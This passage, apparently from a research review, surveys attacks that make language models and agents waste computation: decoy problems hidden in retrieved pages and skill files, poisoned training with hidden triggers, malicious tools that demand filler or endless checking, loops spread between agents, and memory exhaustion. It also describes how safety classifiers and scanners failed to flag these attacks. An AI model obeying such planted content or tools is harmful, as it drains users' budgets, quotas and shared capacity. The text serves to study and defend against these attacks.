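ThinkTrap's prompts usually fail on models they weren't made for. Those made for one version of Llama produced fewer than 800 tokens on other versions, although they worked better on models trained with the same DeepSeek data. The AutoDoS method in *Crabs* (2024) expands a simple question into a tree of sub-questions and refines the tree until the answer becomes very long. Its prompts transferred well in tests involving at least 11 models, probably because a request for a lot of real work does not depend on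 one model's quirks.

In Engorgio, ThinkTrap and AutoDoS, the attacker sends the request. On a pay-per-use service, the attacker pays for every extra token, so the provider earns money unless the attack overloads its servers. These attacks make more sense where somebody else pays. *Crabs* targets free services, and Li and colleagues note that third parties offered free access to four of their eight models. A public chatbot would also be a suitable target, since its operator pays.

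### Decoy problems in other people's requests

OverThink describes an attack that adds extra reasoning to another user's request. The attacker hides a decoy problem in a web page, document or code repository. When an honest user asks a question and the application retrieves that content, the model solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question. The user gets a normal answer, and whoever pays for the model's output, rather than the attacker, also pays for the reasoning spent on the decoy.

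The attacker must be able to edit something the application will read. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the attacker has black-box access to the victim's model, or to a substitute, for testing decoys. A substitute often works. For example, decoys tuned on OpenAI's o1 made DeepSeek-R1 reason 12 times as much, slightly more than decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself did.

In their main test, Kumar and colleagues added a general-purpose decoy to the background text for questions from three datasets, and compared how much nine models, most of them from 2025, reasoned with and without it. On FreshQA questions, which draw on web pages, the decoy raised o1's reasoning from 570 tokens to 7,150, or 13 times as many. On the short passages of SQuAD, it raised it from 160 to 7,440, or 46 times as many, which is the paper's headline figure. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the multiples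 differ mainly because the baselines do. At the output price of Claude Fable 5.2, 7,000 extra tokens would cost 28 cents.

Accuracy usually changed by a few percentage points in either direction, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. The increase in reasoning varied widely. On one type of puzzle, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose only from 440 tokens to 600. On FreshQA, decoys that Kumar and colleagues optimised and fitted to the surrounding text took GPT-5 from 560 tokens to about 15,500.

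Kumar and colleagues also tested coding agents running newer models. They put decoys in skill files, which contain instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The agents' code still passed all its tests.

| Coding agent and model | Reasoning tokens, normal → attacked | Output tokens, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 | 2,657 → 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 | 2,495 → 10,545 |
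| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 | 182 → 389 |

OpenCode did the extra work in its reasoning, which grew by a factor of 12.7. Codex and Claude Code did most of it by writing additional files to solve the decoy, so someone who monitored only their reasoning would miss most of the extra work. When the decoys were in ordinary code files, for example, Claude Code's reasoning grew only from 225 to 253 tokens, while its output grew from 2,495 to 5,314.

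The paper concludes that newer models are more vulnerable. The newest model in its comparison, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, produced about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. These are totals under attack, so part of the increase may come from newer models reasoning more about everything. The results for OpenAI's models are mixed. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 had the same baseline of 560 tokens, and the total under attack rose from 2,180 for o3-mini to 3,610 for GPT-5. On SQuAD, it fell from 4,900 to 2,940. The tests do show that the attack still worked on models from 2026.

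Decoys can also reach a model through images. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant details to pictures, which increased reasoning by a factor of 1.5 in Sonnet 5 and 2.7 in Kimi K2.6. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes placing text in a robot's surroundings, where its camera can see it. This reliably slowed the robot's model only when the text seemed to call for more reasoning.

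### Tampering with the model or overloading part of the server

An attacker who can influence a model's training can make it compute more on ordinary inputs. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues trained networks to activate more of their units on every input, which almost cancelled the benefit of energy-saving chips. The attacker only has to control a few of the training updates, which is realistic when the owner pays an outside firm to train the model or when many people's devices train it jointly. A related method, SkipSponge, edits the parameters of a model that has already been trained.

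The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists similar attacks on language models. BadReasoner and BadThink plant a hidden trigger that makes a model reason at length, and BitHydra flips individual bits in the stored parameters. All of these attacks require much more access than sending a prompt. Sponge poisoning is also hard to measure because it makes every request use more computation, so an operator who never tested a clean copy of the model has no baseline to compare with.

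Some attacks depend on how the server divides up the work. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, which may run on different machines. If most of the tokens go to the same experts, a few machines become a bottleneck while the others wait. This can slow down everyone's answers without adding many calculations in total. Zhang and colleagues' survey cites an attack called RepetitionCurse that exploits this kind of imbalance.

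### Overthinking and drift

The survey sorts excessive generation into two regimes. In *overthinking*, the model writes far more than is useful, but its output stays relevant to the task and it still stops normally. In *unbounded drift*, neither the task nor the normal stopping process reliably controls the output any longer, and the model may repeat itself until something cuts it off. The two can't be told apart by length alone, and one can turn into the other.

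Researchers understand drift better. Studies collected in the survey have found units inside models that detect repeated text and others that amplify the tendency to copy it. Once a model has repeated a phrase, the probability of repeating it again rises quickly, so the loop sustains itself. Some researchers think models fall back on repetition when they cannot find a plausible way to continue. A monitor can also detect a loop by looking for repeated text, without knowing what the user wanted.

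Overthinking is harder to detect because it often looks like an extreme version of normal reasoning. Models also overthink without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models, given a problem that lacked a necessary premise, reasoned in redundant loops when they should have declined to answer. A hard proof may need 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a simple question 200, so an operator can't recognise an excess without knowing which kind of task it is. With a decoy, the reasoning may even be correct and efficient, but the user never asked for it.

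That last case doesn't fit the survey's definition neatly, because solving a decoy is not part of the user's task, yet the model stops normally and answers the question. ThinkTrap is also hard to classify. The survey places it under overthinking, but a prompt of 20 optimised tokens need not contain any task for the output to stay relevant to. Li and colleagues describe its outputs as repetitive in meaning but varied in wording, which helps to explain why a detector that looked for repeated phrases gave little protection. It may be more useful for operators to distinguish attacks by whether the excess can be recognised from the output alone.

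### The ceiling on a single call

In both regimes, an attack confined to one call cannot make the model write more than the maximum output length, M tokens. Zhou and colleagues set M at 16,384 in their experiments. At the output price of Claude Fable 5.2, that much text costs 66 cents, plus the cost of the input. The amplification factor in output tokens is at most M divided by the normal output length. With this limit, a task that normally takes 260 output tokens can grow by a factor of at most 63.

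The limit can contain the harm, but it usually includes the hidden reasoning. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model may therefore reach the limit before it starts to answer, and the customer then pays for an incomplete or empty response. Lowering the limit makes this more likely for honest users with difficult tasks.

The ceiling limits each call but not the number of calls. On Li and colleagues' small server, a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference because new attack prompts arrived faster than the server could finish the old ones. Zhou and colleagues' malicious tools could multiply the tokens used for a task by 658 because an agent makes many calls. The task normally took 87 tokens, and a single call could have multiplied that by at most 188.

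## How do agents multiply the cost?

An agent makes many calls, and each call processes the text accumulated from earlier ones. An attacker who adds a few calls, or a few thousand tokens to each, therefore causes much more extra work than the amount of added text would suggest.

### How retained text adds up

If the first call contains P tokens, each tool result contains T tokens on average, and the host keeps every result in the context, the total input to N calls is N·P + N(N − 1)/2·T tokens. The second term arises because the model reads the first result N − 1 times, the next N − 2 times, and so on.

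Suppose the opening prompt (P) is 2,000 tokens, each tool result (T) is 3,000 tokens, and a malicious tool keeps the agent going for 20 model calls. Over those calls, the model reads 40,000 tokens of opening prompt and 570,000 tokens of tool results, for a total of 610,000. The tool returns only 57,000 tokens before the last call, so the model reads each one ten times on average.

The total is 305 times the size of the first call. But even an honest run needs two calls, one to request the lookup and one to answer, which together read 7,000 tokens. Against that baseline, the amplification factor is about 87. If the task really needed 20 calls, but an honest tool would have returned 300 tokens each time, the honest total would be 97,000 tokens and the factor about 6.

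A longer opening prompt also lowers the factor, despite the higher bill. If the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, the same attack makes it read 970,000 tokens, only 49 times as many as in the first call.

Caching reduces the cost ratio between the two runs from 87 to 14. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, counting only input tokens, the 610,000 tokens cost $4.88 without caching and the honest run's 7,000 cost about 6 cents. With caching, on the same assumptions as before, they cost about 70 cents and 5 cents.

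### Three levers

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang et al.) distinguishes three things an attacker can increase: the context each call reads, the output the model writes, and the number of steps. In the example, doubling the size of each tool result almost doubles the total input, to 1.18 million tokens. Doubling the number of calls almost quadruples it, to 2.42 million. Output costs five times as much per token as uncached input, and if the host keeps the output, the model reads it again in every later call. Without caching, five such readings cost as much as writing the output.

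Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a larger context on its own in eight sessions with one model. The agent had to look up a document spread over three pages. The tool's name and description stayed the same, and its answers always contained the right facts. In some sessions, the tool added 400 tokens of padding to its first answer only. In one of these sessions, the next three model calls each had about 400 more input tokens than in a session without padding. When the tool padded every answer, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions.

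A larger context adds little to the cost of a short task. In another test, attacked and honest runs all took four turns, and the attacked runs cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the honest ones after cache discounts.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the number of turns vary. They ran 243 sessions with six kinds of attack on six families of models. Some attacks returned padding along with a reason to ask for more, others sent the agent back and forth between several tools, and one asked the model for long analyses. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times that of the first call.

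The amounts of money were much smaller than one might expect from that number. Of the 69 attacked sessions with a list price, the most expensive cost $3.404 and the median cost about $0.72. None of the nine honest sessions with a list price cost more than $0.025. The most expensive attacked session cost 136 times as much as the most expensive honest one, but the honest sessions had a different task, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.

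Much of the variation was associated with how many turns the agent took. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the correlation between the average number of turns and the average multiplication factor was 0.79. For example, Llama-3.3-70B always stopped within two turns when the tool sent large results from the start, and its total input averaged 23 times that of the first call. When the tool began with small results and enlarged them later, the average rose to 386 times. An attacker may therefore drain more by starting with small results that don't end the session early.

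### A tool that withholds its answer

The malicious tools that Zhou and colleagues tested in *Beyond Max Tokens* make an agent produce more output and take more steps. Such a tool keeps its name and message format, and eventually returns the correct data. Until then, it replies that the procedure is incomplete and that the next request must include a long stretch of filler. The model writes the filler in its request to the tool, so none of it appears in the answer. An automated search tried many wordings and favoured those that produced long runs in which the agent still finished its task.

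Zhou and colleagues ran six models on 464 tasks from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Under attack, the models wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per task, depending on the model and the collection. The agent went through the whole procedure and still gave a correct answer in 76 to 96% of tasks, while with benign tools it succeeded in 84 to 100%. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also placed decoy problems from OverThink in the user's question, but these never raised a model's average output much above 13,000 tokens.

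The attack made about six tool calls per task, each limited to 16,384 output tokens, so these results are close to the maximum possible of about 98,000. The extra output also raised energy use by a factor of 100 to 560, and an ordinary workload on the same machines ran at about half its usual speed.

The experiment's main weakness is its simulator. Each task involved one tool with prepared answers, and the agent could produce the filler only by writing it out.

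### The same trick in a deployed agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a similar scheme in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Users extend it by installing skills, which can include code as well as instructions and often come from strangers. Their malicious skill instructed the agent to complete several rounds of "verification", each with a long sequence of filler, before it could get the data it needed.

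Unlike the simulated agents, these agents could run programs, and they soon wrote short scripts to generate the filler. The scripts removed most of the extra output, but the agents still had to write and correct them, deal with rejected attempts and read the growing history at every step. The table compares normal requests with the most demanding version of the attack.

| Model | Input tokens, normal → attacked | Factor | Cost, normal → attacked |
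|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.19 → $1.01 |

Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens in the attacked run, so nearly all of the added cost came from input. DeepSeek started using scripts early, and its input hardly changed when the filler became 40 times as long. Its ability to program protected it from longer filler, but not from the attack's other ways of raising the cost.

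The Claude run was the most expensive and would have cost the user about a dollar. Its history outgrew the context window, the host compressed it, and the agent never returned the right result. In the two less demanding versions, Claude returned the right result for 74 and 80 cents.

These dollar figures are upper limits because Dong, Guo and colleagues priced all input at the full rate, although 91 to 95% of it came from the cache. Their baseline is an ordinary request to the same agent, which may not be the same task without the attack. They also note that OpenClaw includes the instructions of every enabled skill in every call, so a long skill adds to the bill even when nobody uses it.

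### A truthful tool that keeps the agent checking

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a company that sells business software for a flat subscription and pays for the model behind the software's agent. The attacker is a customer who submits an outside tool for the agent to use, then gives the agent a task. The attack needs no padding, filler or false statement.

In one example, the customer asks the agent to create a chat channel for a team and to confirm that the staff directory has finished synchronising. The tool correctly reports whether it has. If colleagues keep changing the directory, synchronisation never finishes, so the agent keeps checking after it has created the channel.

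Using Qwen3.8-27B, the agent made a median of five calls when the directory was idle. When updates continued, it kept checking until it reached its turn limit, making 40 calls with a limit of 40 turns and 200 with a limit of 200.

Yu and colleagues also varied the parts of the attack. When they installed the tool but left the original request unchanged, the agent never used it. When they added the request without the tool, the agent made seven calls. When the updates stopped after ten changes, the agent detected this and finished normally, but only after 37 calls. A tool that falsely reported unfinished work every time led to 40 calls, the same number as the truthful one.

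The attack passed the original task checks in all reported runs, which covered selected tasks from ten benchmarks. The largest increase came from Claude Sonnet 5 on the AppWorld benchmark, where requests to other software rose from 29 to about 2,720, a factor of 94. However, the number of requests predicts the bill poorly. In a separate set of matched runs, token use rose by a median factor of only 8.7. In many tasks, Sonnet 5 stopped checking sooner than the other models, and in the channel task it stopped by itself after 26 calls.

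Yu and colleagues simulated the continuing updates, which the attacker cannot control in their threat model. A real attacker would need a service that happened to stay busy, or enough access to keep it busy.

This case is also hard to fit into a definition of excess work. An honest customer who wanted to know that the directory was up to date might type the same request, and the agent would do the same work at the same cost. The attacker's checks are wasteful because the attacker has no use for the answer, but nothing in the tool or the request shows this.

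### Loops, malfunctions and groups of agents

An attacker who doesn't need the task to succeed can trap the agent in a loop. *Breaking Agents*, a 2025 paper by Boyang Zhang and colleagues, describes inputs that make agents repeat actions or do irrelevant ones. Zhou and colleagues note that this often makes the task fail. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an attacker can hide a trigger in the model during training. When the trigger appears, agents that write code, operate a computer or shop online get stuck or repeat themselves.

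A loop can also spread between agents. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in a group a message that made it repeat an action and pass the message on. Each agent that received the message did the same. They tested groups built with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for running several agents together, and measured the share of agents that became stuck.

In groups of ten agents that shared all their messages, the attack blocked 79% of those running GPT-4o mini in AutoGen and 92% in Camel. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it blocked 30% and 36%. The attack reached its full effect within about two rounds. When agents could message only certain others, as in a chain or a ring, it blocked 57 to 98% of them, while a simpler injected instruction blocked 32 to 82%. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

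The CORBA experiments did not measure tokens or money, but the growth formula suggests what sharing would do to the bill. Suppose each of k agents sends a message of m tokens per round, and every agent keeps all the messages. After R rounds, the group has read this many tokens:

k·R·P + k²·m·R(R − 1)/2

Ten agents read 100 times as much message text as a single agent that talks to itself, because there are ten times as many readers and each has ten times as much to read. This assumes that the agents keep every message and that no limit stops them, but group chats between agents are often built this way. A blocked group does no useful work, so its operator would probably notice the attack sooner than the victim of a tool that eventually returns the right answer.

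### What the host forgets to delete

An agent's history takes up memory as well as tokens, and the host may also store other data, such as downloaded files and logs. Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource consumption finds limited research on how an agent's components use resources, with memory largely unexplored. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, examined this part of the problem in 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen of the flaws now have identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

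The testing program AgentDoS first searches an agent's code for places where it stores data without a size limit. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests that should lead the agent to those places. The program measures how much memory or disk space each request uses, revises the most promising ones, and repeats this until the agent stops responding.

An attacker's options for exploiting a flaw depend on when the agent releases the resource. Some data is deleted after each request, so a single request has to be large enough to exhaust the machine. Other data lasts until the chat session ends and can build up over many messages. The agent never deletes the rest, so an attacker can add to it over many sessions. For example, one agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 MB, but it never deleted the files. About 33 of them would fill a 10 GB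 disk, the size Luo and colleagues used when a project didn't state its own requirements.

Another agent kept the whole conversation in memory but, by default, sent none of the earlier messages to the model. This saved tokens, but it also meant that the model's context window didn't limit the conversation's length, so the conversation could grow until the machine ran out of memory.

These attacks belong with the others because they also turn a request that takes little effort to send into disproportionate work for the victim. But they end in an outage, and the bill may hardly change. Luo and colleagues tested whether the agent stopped responding, so there is no amplification factor to report. The results also depend on the machine. With a hundred times the disk space, the same agent would still have the flaw, but its operator would have much more time to find it before an outage.

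### Why a correct answer hides the attack

A user who asks an agent for a fact usually judges it by whether the answer is right. If it is, the user has no reason to read the log, and the operator records another successful task. *OTora* describes another attack of this type, which is designed to increase the agent's reasoning or tool use while keeping the result correct.

Automatic monitors can miss the extra work for a similar reason. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and gave complete records of the runs to two safety classifiers, Qwen-Guard and Llama-Guard. Each of the three methods flagged fewer than 3% of the runs with malicious tools, but often flagged the OverThink decoys. The filler looked like a required step, unlike the decoys, which had nothing to do with the task. The classifiers also checked for unsafe content, which the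 filler didn't contain.

The attack in OverServe is even harder to find by inspecting its parts. Yu and colleagues ran 22 of their tools through five scanners of the kind companies use, and none raised an alert. One research detector flagged three tools, and another flagged one. Each tool works as described, and the excess appears only when the agent combines it with a particular request and a busy service.

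Dong, Guo and colleagues point out that even when the final answer is correct, the user may see the work in progress. In one successful run, the attack added nine model calls and 56 seconds to Gemini's task. This extra work would be obvious in a chat window that shows every tool call, but mostly hidden in a terminal that shows only brief progress messages. If the task ran overnight as a scheduled job, nobody would notice until they checked the usage records.

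Operators could spot the extra tokens in usage records, but they would need to know how many tokens are normal. In the honest sessions that Zhang and colleagues ran, the median total input was 1 to 55 times the input of the first call, depending on the model. One honest GPT-4o session reached 209 times. When a malicious tool padded its results, the median for GPT-4o mini was only 107 times, so a single threshold for both models would either flag some honest work or miss most of those attacks.

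The records can also make the wrong person look responsible. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who fills most of an agent's memory or disk and then leaves. The next ordinary user exceeds the limit, and the crash looks to the maintainer like that user's fault.

Keeping the answer correct restricts the attacker, because the tool has to release the data before the agent gives up or reaches a limit. An endless loop avoids this restriction, but somebody is likely to notice a task that never finishes.

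### Why the factors cannot be ranked

The studies report very different numbers, and it is tempting to conclude that the attack with a factor of 14,293 is the most dangerous. The factors measure different things:

| Study | What it counts | Baseline | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in a session | First call of the same session | 14,293 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per task | Same tasks with benign tools | 658 times |
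| Yu and colleagues | Tool calls or requests | Original task without the attack | 94 times |
| Dong, Guo and colleagues | Input tokens per request | Ordinary request to the same agent | 16.4 times |

The factor for the invented run of 20 calls depends heavily on how it is measured. It is 305 by the measure in the table's first row, 87 relative to the honest run's input, and 10 when counting calls, as Yu and colleagues usually do.

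An attack that adds fewer tokens can still produce a larger factor if the baseline is small. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 658 comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, which wrote 57,255 tokens under attack and 87 without it. That was the lowest output under attack of any model on either collection. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack on ToolBench, but its factor was only 66 because it normally wrote 1,298. In the Clawdrain tests, the attack added more tokens to Claude's input than to Gemini's and raised its cost by about three times as much, but Gemini's factor was three times as high.

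The baseline in Zhang and colleagues' study is particularly small because it leaves out every later call that an honest run would also make. Mistral Large, the model that reached 14,293, had a median of about 24 in honest sessions. The ratio of the two, roughly 600, is a fairer indication of the attack's effect, though still rough because the tasks differed.

The figures also summarise results in different ways. The 14,293 comes from a single extreme session, while the 658 is a ratio of averages over about 200 tasks. Dong, Guo and colleagues report medians, and Yu and colleagues report results for selected tasks. The same model can also vary widely from run to run. In one group of 11 attacked sessions with Llama-3.3-70B, at least six ended after the first call, while another reached 2,437 times its first call.

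The studies differ much less in dollars than in multiplication factors. The highest factors in the table range from 16 to 14,293, but the most expensive session cost $3.40 in Zhang and colleagues' study and $1.01 in the Clawdrain tests. Mistral Large's 57,255 tokens would cost $2.29 at the output price of Claude Fable 5.2, plus the cost of the input. These amounts don't give a ranking either, because the models had different prices and the studies treated caching differently. But they suggest that one attacked task costs the victim a few dollars at most under the limits used in these experiments. A large loss would require many tasks, a more expensive model or much higher limits.

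Yu and colleagues compared several attacks using the same two models, two tasks and limit of 40 turns. Their own attack, OverServe, multiplied the number of calls by 7 to 10. LoopTrap, which interferes with an agent's judgement of when it has finished, multiplied it by 2.5 to 10, and two other attacks by less than 2. On one task, OverServe and LoopTrap both reached exactly 10, because a normal run took four calls and the limit stopped both attacks at 40. The comparison therefore can't show which of the two would have cost more without the limit.

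These factors leave out the attacker's costs, such as the many trial runs in Zhou and colleagues' search for effective wording, or the language models used to write and review OverServe's tools. Zhang and colleagues cite a review that recommends reporting tokens, delay, cost, the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity together. With those figures, an operator could estimate the likely loss and whether an attacker would find the attack worthwhile.

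## What can be drained besides the operator's money?

Most companies could absorb a loss of a few dollars per attacked task. The same attack can do more harm if it uses up something the operator can't quickly buy more of, or something that belongs to someone else.

### Token quotas

A token quota limits how much AI an organisation, team or employee may use in a given period. The model provider or the employer sets the quota. *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the company's monthly budgets range from $100 to $1,000, and that anyone who wants more has to make a business case.

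Thirty sessions like the most expensive one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments would use up a $100 budget. Salesforce would hardly notice the money, but if the budget is a hard cap, the employee loses access for the rest of the month or spends time asking for more.

Ordinary work can exhaust a quota too. Hale (2026), in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*, reported in July that troops had used up their allowances faster than the Army expected. Agents make such overruns more likely. Global News quotes an estimate that they use from 50 to hundreds of times more tokens in a single conversation. Ordinary overruns also help an attacker, because a team that often runs out early has little reason to suspect sabotage.

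### The joint guidance of October 2026

In October 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience* (Canadian document number ITSM.00.125). According to gHale, the agencies tell organisations to prepare for token exhaustion, which can happen without an attacker, and for degraded or unavailable AI services, as well as for denial-of-tokens and denial-of-wallet attacks.

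It makes sense to separate denial of tokens from denial of wallet because they call for opposite responses. Raising the limit restores service after a denial of tokens, at least for a while, but lets a denial of wallet run up a larger bill. However, *AI代理人引發安全擔憂 國際網路安全局發布Token消耗指南* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the guidance, uses "denial of wallet" for both, applying it to complex or looping queries that drain either a quota or a budget until legitimate services stop.

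The agencies recommend dividing AI capacity into three tiers. According to 吳, cyber defence and incident response come first, then core business such as compliance and policy analysis, and finally everyday tasks such as writing emails. An organisation can slow down these everyday tasks when demand is high. gHale adds that owners of critical infrastructure should work out which essential functions depend on AI and plan for having less of it during an outage, an incident or a busy period.

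In an invented example, an organisation has a quota of 100 million tokens a day. Cyber defence normally needs 10 million, core business 30 million and everyday tasks 40 million. An attacker's emails then make the staff's email assistants use another 60 million. Without tiers, if demand is steady, the quota runs out after about 17 hours, and cyber defence stops along with everything else. With tiers, cyber defence and core business get all the tokens they need, and everyday tasks, which would now use 100 million, get the remaining 60 million.

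But suppose the attacker sets off false alarms instead, and the security agents spend 90 million extra tokens investigating them. Their priority now entitles them to the whole quota, so the rest of the organisation gets nothing. This attack is plausible because security agents have to read suspicious emails, logs and other material that attackers can write or influence. A ceiling on the top tier would protect the rest of the organisation, but it might also stop the security agents during a real incident.

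SecurityWeek warns that a major malware outbreak could require thousands of simultaneous investigations by AI and use up a quarter's security budget in a weekend. In this hypothetical case, the attack would raise the defenders' costs even though it wasn't aimed at their budget.

### Other customers' time

On shared machines, people unconnected to the attacked task may have to wait. Dong, Zhang and colleagues measured this on a small rented server, where one attacker among ten users noticeably delayed the other nine.

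How long they wait depends heavily on how busy the machines already were. In the simplest standard model of a queue, one machine handles requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average time from sending a request to getting the result is:

S ÷ (1 − ρ)

S is the average time the machine needs for one request, and ρ is the fraction of the time it is busy. Suppose S is 10 seconds. If the machine is busy 80% of the time, a request takes 50 seconds on average, most of it spent in the queue. If an attacker adds enough similar requests to keep it busy 95% of the time, the average rises to 200 seconds. The attacker has added less than a fifth to the machine's work, but requests take four times as long. On a machine busy only 30% of the time, the same extra work would raise the average from about 14 seconds to 18.

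These numbers are only a guide, because real servers process requests in batches and large providers can move work to other machines. But the formula shows why an amplification factor is little help in predicting delay unless the spare capacity is also known. The other customers' usage records would look normal, since the extra tokens count as someone else's usage.

### Energy and batteries

Extra computation always uses extra energy, but on mains power the cost is often tiny. In the translation experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, the most demanding inputs used 239 joules each, compared with 9 for ordinary text. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100,000 of the demanding inputs would add about $1 to the electricity bill.

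The same attack can do more harm to a device that runs on a battery. At the experiment's rates, a 15 watt-hour phone battery, which holds 54,000 joules, could power 6,000 ordinary translations but only about 226 of the demanding ones. The comparison is only illustrative, because a phone's chip would use different amounts of energy from the experiment's graphics card. But once the battery is drained, the owner can't use the phone until they charge it, which may matter far more than the price of the electricity.

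Frank Stajano and Ross Anderson described this attack in *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), long before phones could run language models, and called it "sleep deprivation torture". The attacker keeps a battery-powered device from entering its power-saving mode by sending it requests that look legitimate. Once the battery is flat, the attacker can leave, and the device stays disabled. A flood against a server, by contrast, usually disables it only while the flood continues.

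Some batteries are also very hard to replace. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues showed that they could keep an implantable heart defibrillator in continual radio contact, which could drain its battery early and leave the patient needing surgery to replace it. The defibrillator did not use AI, but the example shows that the harm from wasted energy depends on the device and has little to do with the price of energy.

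### The provider's margin

Under flat pricing, each extra token costs the subscriber nothing and reduces the provider's profit. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. When Anthropic announced weekly limits on its subscriptions that July, it said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models.

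If "tens of thousands" means at least $20,000, that customer used computing worth at least 100 times the subscription price at list prices. Those prices are probably well above what the computing cost Anthropic. The loss was smaller still if the machines would otherwise have been idle, but if they were busy, it also includes what other customers would have paid for the capacity.

Neither company was describing sabotage, and the subscribers presumably wanted the work. But an attacker could exploit the same prices by making a subscriber's agent do useless work, as in the OverServe attack on a software company that charges a flat fee.

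Providers can pass this cost on by changing their terms. Splunk reports that Anthropic stopped letting flat-rate plans run fleets of agents. Such a restriction also affects light users, who lose the option to run them. An attack on a provider's margin may therefore harm its subscribers more than the provider, though by then the losses are much harder to trace.

### Services that agents call

When an agent keeps checking an outside service, the service's owner has to handle the requests. In Yu and colleagues' most extreme test, the attack multiplied such requests by 94. The agent's operator can at least see its own token bill, but the service's owner sees only heavy traffic from what may be a legitimate customer.

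The best-documented harm of this kind comes from crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, described one case in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024). A faulty crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month by fetching the same files repeatedly, which cost the site more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges.

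Crawlers can also strain a website when they are working properly. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots made about 35% of page views but caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. By these figures, the average bot page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a human one. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, where delivering them takes few resources. Bots also read obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. An agent researching an unusual topic would have the same effect on a smaller scale.

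These crawlers were careless or simply thorough, but an attacker could exploit such crawlers deliberately. In January 2025 the security researcher Benjamin Flesch reported that a single request to ChatGPT's servers could make OpenAI's crawler visit one website thousands of times. The website's owner would bear most of the cost, and the traffic would appear to come from OpenAI. Such an attack drains a third party and uses the AI company's machines to amplify the traffic.

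### People's time

AI has made plausible reports much easier to write than to check. In 2019, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began offering rewards for reports of security flaws. By January 2026 they had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. They then ended the programme, largely because they were receiving so many worthless reports, many written with AI.

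In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that each security report occupied three or four members of the project's seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. A report therefore took 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work, while the person who sent it may have spent a few minutes with a chatbot.

Stenberg later wrote that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% to below 5%. At 15%, the team had to reject five or six reports for each real vulnerability, which took at least eight or nine hours by Stenberg's estimate. At 5%, it had to reject 19, which took at least 28 hours. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that only about 20% of submissions were AI "slop", so many of the invalid reports must have had other, more ordinary faults.

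AI can also save maintainers time. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find a long list of possible problems in curl, which led to dozens of fixes. A rule against AI-written reports would have excluded his list too.

The senders in the curl flood apparently wanted a reward, not to exhaust the team, so the flood was not a cost-based attack as defined here. Removing the bounty gives such people less reason to send reports they haven't checked, but it wouldn't deter someone who wanted to keep the maintainers busy while exploiting a real flaw. That attacker might even welcome the change if it also discouraged honest researchers. A quick check that rejects reports without a working demonstration would help in both cases, until AI can produce convincing false demonstrations.

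Attackers sometimes wear people down deliberately. In 2022 an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused several and eventually accepted one. Many agents similarly request a person's approval for risky actions. An attacker who can trigger enough of these requests may get a dangerous one past a tired reviewer, and the operator pays for the reviewer's time even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

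### Using someone else's computing

Resource hijacking also leaves the victim with less computing, but the attacker wants to use it rather than waste it. A familiar example is running models on somebody else's account with stolen credentials. *LeechHijack* (2025) describes a less obvious method, in which the attacker publishes a malicious tool for agents that use the Model Context Protocol. The tool works as advertised until a trigger activates a hidden function. The tool then fetches tasks from the attacker, and the user's agent carries them out as if they were part of its own job.

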